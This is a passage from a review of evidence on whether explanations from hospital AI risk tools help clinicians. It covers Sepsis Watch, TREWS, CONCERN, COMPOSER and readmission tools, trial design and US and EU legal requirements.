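Clinicians' enthusiasm for a proposed tool does not reliably predict how they will respond to the real one. In the Zurich survey, clinicians rated their intention to use the tool at 6.37 out of 7 before a prototype existed. Their expectations of how useful and easy it would be accounted for only 15.8% of the variation in those ratings. When clinicians from the unit later tried the prototype, they found part of the explanation unhelpful and had little time for its interactive features.

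Similarly, participants in the COVID-19 admission study said that feature contributions were important, but seeing them did not measurably change their trust, understanding or satisfaction. In the sepsis think-aloud study, clinicians rated the AI as more useful with a SHAP chart, but they matched its advice about as often without one.

Greater confidence does not necessarily make clinicians' decisions more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a test of AICare, an interactive tool that shows feature importance, with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. They rated their trust in it at 5.18 out of 7 on average. They were significantly more confident with the tool than without it (p = 0.018), but their diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve. Without the tool they had no AI at all, so the prediction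 may have raised their confidence more than the explanation did.

Reviews of trust have the same limitation. Of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, five found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that explanations could increase or decrease trust, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. More trust is an improvement only if clinicians had trusted the model too little. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a summary of a review of 45 studies, warns that explanations may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations.

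The usual experiments would not fully test what clinicians are asking for. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticizes researchers for concentrating on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance. These measures suit a tool that proposes a diagnosis for the clinician to accept or reject, but are less suitable for SepsisLab, which may suggest repeating a lactate test and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. A doctor could follow every suggestion and still treat the patient too late, or decline a test because an examination has already provided the information.

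A better trial of such a tool would record how soon patients with sepsis received treatment, how many patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics, and how many extra tests the tool prompted. To test whether the information clinicians ask for helps, researchers would have to give some clinicians the risk score alone, others the score with a SHAP chart, and others the score with trends or suggested tests. All three groups would need to see both right and wrong predictions.

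## Explanations in sepsis, deterioration and readmission tools used in hospitals

Some risk tools used in hospitals give staff only a risk category, while others list the measurements behind it. Studies of these tools show how clinicians use explanations during real shifts, when other patients are waiting. But the main studies do not compare the same tool with and without its explanation. They also describe tools that show stars, categories and short lists rather than SHAP charts, so they are only indirect evidence about SHAP.

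| Tool | Who received its output | What they saw | What researchers studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | Nurses, who phoned emergency physicians | Risk category and clinical data, but no reasons for the score | Interviews and observation |
| TREWS (sepsis) | Physicians and nurses | Alert with a list of inputs, the most important ones starred | Interviews |
| CONCERN (deterioration) | Nurses, physicians and physician assistants | Coloured circle, with the importance of five categories on a second screen | Interviews |
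| COMPOSER (sepsis) | Emergency nurses | Alert with the model's top reasons | Deaths and treatment |
| La Crosse readmission tool | Ward staff and discharge planners | Risk category, risk factors and recommendations | Readmissions and informal feedback |

### Sepsis Watch

Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department without trying to explain its risk scores. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built and introduced the tool. A neural network calculates every adult patient's risk each hour. Patients with a score above 60% appear in red on an iPad, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black.

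A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the iPad and phones the emergency physician about each of these patients. The physician doesn't see the app. The nurse passes on the risk category, and the physician decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. At the 60% threshold, only about 20% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Sepsis Watch uses phone calls because an earlier system's pop-up warnings had failed. The pop-ups appeared in the health record, more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them. With Sepsis Watch, one nurse screens the warnings for everyone else.

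The team had several reasons for not explaining the scores. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, so there was no agreed account of the illness for an explanation to match. American rules promote a standard treatment whatever the cause, so the reasons for a score would rarely change how a physician treated the patient. Clinicians also use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, as long as they know how reliable the results are.

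Instead, the team tried to earn trust through training and accountability. It tested the model on the hospital's own patients and trained nurses one to one during their shifts. A committee that included nursing and medical leaders met monthly to discuss complaints and individual cases. Staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, laid out like a drug label, listing the model's accuracy and intended use. It included warnings that nobody had tested the model in intensive care and that the model gives no rationale for high scores.

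The nurses then began to supply reasons themselves, reading the patient's chart before phoning so that they could answer the physician's questions. The designers had not asked them to do this. The explanation the physician received therefore described the patient rather than the model. Such an explanation can include facts the model never received. It can also make a false alarm sound convincing, because the nurse may find good clinical reasons for concern that had nothing to do with the score.

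An independently funded anthropologist did 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Staff may have trusted the model too much at first, but they adjusted with experience. The study shows that a hospital can routinely use a model without explanations, but not whether explanations would have helped, because no group of nurses had them. Most of the evidence also comes from the people who built the tool.

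### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) explains its sepsis alerts on a page in the patient's health record. The page lists the measurements the model uses, with the patient's values, and marks the most important measurements with stars. The physician can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information is available.

The software chooses the stars by replacing one value at a time with the population average and recalculating the risk. This is simpler than SHAP and can give different results. Suppose that the invented sepsis patient's predicted risk of 36% would fall by 20 points with an average lactate and by 16 points with an average respiratory rate. The SHAP values were 15 and 11 points. The two drops add up to more than the 26-point rise from the baseline because each includes all of the extra risk from having both abnormalities.

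Replacing one value at a time can also miss important inputs. If a patient had both a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and either alone were enough to raise the risk from 10% to 36%, correcting just one would leave it at 36%. Neither would get a star, whereas SHAP would attribute 13 percentage points to each. The stars also don't show whether a value raised or lowered the risk, because the software ranks values by the size of the change.

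*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a community hospital. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly assumed that it checked each measurement against a fixed threshold. The clinicians did not think that knowing the model's logic for a particular patient would change their decision. They also had little time to explore the tool's features, such as the stars.

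Clinicians came to trust TREWS mainly by watching how it behaved with different patients. Recommendations from colleagues and department heads also helped, as did the chance to question the developers. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own, which can't be learned from a star beside a lactate value.

The timing of the alerts may also have made explanations less necessary. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. A physician could then look for evidence of sepsis at the bedside, whereas an earlier warning would leave less to check. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested evidence from trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

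Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Henry and colleagues report that users of most other systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. The high response rate is evidence that clinicians used TREWS, but not that they used the stars.

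The interviews probably give a favourable picture of TREWS, because Henry and colleagues spoke only to clinicians who had kept using it and agreed to be interviewed. All of them were also comparing it with an older alert that one physician called "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test.

### CONCERN

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) predicts deterioration from the way nurses document their care. Nurses who are worried about a patient may record vital signs more often or use different language in their notes, and the model learns from these patterns.

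Staff see a green, yellow or red circle for each patient. Clicking the circle opens a second screen that shows the relative importance of five categories: the content of nursing notes, how often staff write notes, how often they record vital signs, how often they comment on vital signs, and the administration of medication. The screen also shows the record entries that contributed to each category and a graph of the patient's risk during the stay.

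*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two Mass General Brigham hospitals. The interviewees had used CONCERN for one to six months. Unlike the TREWS users, many wanted to know why a particular patient's circle had changed colour. They often hoped for a single feature or value that explained the change, but there may be no such value when a model combines many inputs.

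Others were content with less detail because they treated the circle as just one piece of evidence. The amount of explanation clinicians want may therefore depend on how heavily they rely on the tool. One physician expected to rely on it more when covering patients they did not know well at night. That physician would then have more need of an explanation, but would also be less able to judge it because they knew less about the patient.

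Clinicians mostly judged CONCERN's accuracy by whether the colour matched their own impression of the patient. None asked for a measure of the prediction's certainty, although the clinicians in Toronto had wanted one for a hypothetical tool. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that people may judge a tool differently once they use it with real patients.

Knowing what the model counts helped some clinicians criticize it. One physician recalled a yellow circle for a patient who was not deteriorating and attributed it to frequent documentation for other reasons. A nurse doubted that note frequency meant much, because the nurse wrote a note at the end of every shift whatever had happened. Both used knowledge of hospital work that was not in the model. These are recollections, so they do not show how often such reasoning leads to better decisions.

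Explaining CONCERN to nurses can also change the data it uses. Some nurses wanted to know how to document "correctly" for the score, and some said they had changed their documentation, or would change it, to make the score match their own view of the patient. The model learned from notes and comments that nurses wrote for other purposes. If nurses start adding comments to turn a circle yellow, those comments will no longer mean what they did in the training data. Schwartz and colleagues point out that this could affect the model's performance and add to nurses' paperwork. An explanation based on lactate carries less of this risk because a nurse's documentation doesn't change the patient's lactate level.

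One nurse said a red circle could serve as evidence in a request for more intensive care. But the circle is red partly because of what nurses have written, so a physician who hears that the nurse is worried and also sees a red circle may count the same worry twice.

Staff may find a warning useful even if they do not trust it. Several CONCERN users valued the warning as a prompt to look at the patient again. Schwartz and colleagues note a similar finding for Sepsis Watch in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews with 15 frontline clinicians. Physicians in that study said they watched a patient more closely even when they distrusted the model's output.

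Schwartz and colleagues saw no tendency for participants to rely too much on CONCERN, but interviews are a weak test of that, and the participants knew the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team. The pandemic had also limited training, which may explain why some participants understood the system poorly.

### Readmission tools

Mayo Clinic tested a commercial readmission tool at its hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, from 2018 to 2019. Early each morning, the tool produced a report on every high-risk patient, with a risk category, the factors that contributed to it and recommended actions. The 26 possible recommendations included a referral to physical therapy and a plan for managing pain. Staff marked high-risk patients with a purple dot on the ward whiteboard and discussed the recommendations at a daily meeting. Discharge planners also reviewed them with physicians.

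Staff criticized the recommendations, saying that very dissimilar patients often received the same ones and that some were inappropriate. The project team thought the most useful part was identifying high-risk patients, which led nurses, physicians and planners to discuss them together. This feedback was informal and concerned the recommendations more than the list of risk factors.

Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues (2020) also found mixed opinions when they surveyed staff at three primary-care clinics for *A lesson in implementation*. The clinics used software that identified patients with diabetes at risk of poor blood-sugar control and recommended what to do. After the software was introduced, favourable responses about the coordination of care rose from 11 to 21, and unfavourable ones fell from 14 to three. Yet only 14% of users would recommend the software. They most liked how it prompted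 team discussion and least liked its recommendations.

The readmission rate in La Crosse was 8.1% during the six-month pilot, down from 11.4% in the same months a year earlier. At three other hospitals in the same health system, the rate fell from 9.3% to 8.8%. Subtracting that change leaves a reduction of 2.8 percentage points in La Crosse, or about a quarter of its original rate.

The figures for high-risk patients are harder to interpret. Their readmission rate fell from 43% to 34%, according to the published results. The tool classed 611 of 2,460 hospital stays as high-risk. If 34% of those stays had led to a readmission, they alone would have produced an overall rate of 8.4%, higher than the rate reported for all patients. The high-risk and overall rates must therefore be based on different patients or definitions, or one of them is wrong.

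Readmissions also fell after the introduction of a tool with a much simpler output. *An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* describes a smartphone app for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The app calculates a patient's risk percentile from four inputs, and staff use it to choose a care plan. The readmission rate fell from 8.6% in the two years before the app to 6.2% in the three and a half years after it. This relative fall of 28% is about as large as the one in La Crosse. The fall may have had other causes, because the study had no comparison hospitals and the later period included the start of the pandemic. Still, if the app had shown a list of risk factors, a hospital could easily have credited the list with the fall.

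### Why better outcomes are not evidence for explanations

COMPOSER is a sepsis model used in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. Fewer patients died after its introduction. When a nurse opens a high-risk patient's chart, an alert shows the top features behind the risk score. The nurse can respond that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are in progress, or that they will notify a physician immediately. Nurses chose to notify a physician after more than half of the alerts.

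*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis before and after COMPOSER's alerts began. In the first five months with the alerts, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model that adjusted for the season, the patients' age and illnesses and other factors predicted that 11.4% would have died without them, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 lives. The rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen.

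Even if COMPOSER saved all of those lives, the study does not show whether the tool's explanations helped. Nurses received the score, the alert and the reasons on the same day, along with a button for messaging the physician. They had also attended educational sessions and received frequent feedback. Boussina and colleagues add that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis. Any of the other changes could have led to earlier treatment even if nobody read the reasons.

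Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, although nurses at both saw the same kind of alert. The difference may be due to chance or to how each department worked, and the display alone would not easily explain it.

Comparisons between patients within a hospital can also be confounded. Patients in San Diego received antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a physician. But nurses probably did so more often for patients who looked seriously ill, and physicians would have treated many of those patients quickly anyway. Boussina and colleagues also cite a five-hospital study of TREWS that found lower mortality when a clinician had confirmed the alert. That study was not randomized, and clinicians may confirm alerts more readily when the case is clear or the shift is quiet.

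How a tool delivers its warning can also matter. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomized trials, found positive results in ten of 14 trials of prediction and decision support. In the trials with neutral or mixed results, the software often interrupted clinicians with alerts they had to respond to. If a hospital replaces such alerts with a less intrusive display and adds explanations at the same time, it cannot tell which change helped.

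### Randomizing the explanation

Researchers can measure the effect of one part of a tool by keeping the rest the same. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* measured the effect of sending alerts in this way. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital, the same algorithm monitored 571 patients on eight medical units, and the software sent its alerts to the rapid response team for some patients and hid them for the others. With the alerts, 17.8% of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% without them.

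Researchers have also tested CONCERN in a randomized trial, choosing at random which hospital units would display its predictions. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes the protocol. The trial can show whether CONCERN as a whole benefits patients, but not whether its second screen adds any benefit beyond the coloured circle.

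To test the second screen, every unit would need to have the circle. More generally, in a trial of explanations, all clinicians would get the same score and the same training in how to respond, and the same alert would go to the same people at the same threshold. The software would then add the contributing features to a randomly chosen half of the alerts.

Assigning explanations patient by patient would be simplest, but the same nurse would then see alerts with and without explanations. A nurse who learned from the explained alerts that length of stay often influences the model's predictions could use that knowledge to judge the unexplained ones. The trial would then underestimate the effect of explanations. Assigning explanations by department avoids most of this problem but requires more patients because departments differ in other ways.

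Death would be an impractical main outcome for a trial. A trial would need about 12,800 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 9.5% to 8.5% at the usual significance level. The two departments in San Diego treated 1,152 such patients in 145 days, so they would need almost nine years to fill both groups.

The nurses' responses would be easier to study. If nurses notify a physician after 55% of alerts without an explanation, about 370 alerts in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 65% with one. But the researchers would have to analyse correct and false alerts separately. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, and earlier work suggests that about one in five is correct, so collecting enough correct alerts would take about 16 months, and enough false ones about four. The real trial would have to be larger, because the same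 nurse's responses to different alerts are not independent.

If clinicians have to click to see an explanation, the software should also record whether they do. If hardly any of them click, the trial may find no effect even though the explanation helps those who read it. A hospital would still learn that providing the explanation in that form achieves little.

### Legal requirements

Neither the main American statute on clinical decision support nor the European Union's AI Act specifically requires feature attributions. The American statute, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A tool that fails this condition can still be legal, but the Food and Drug Administration may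 regulate it as a device. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires oversight by people who understand the danger of overreliance and can overrule the system. A SHAP chart might help a developer meet these requirements, but it leaves out much of what a clinician would need for a review, such as which patients the model learned from and how often it is wrong.
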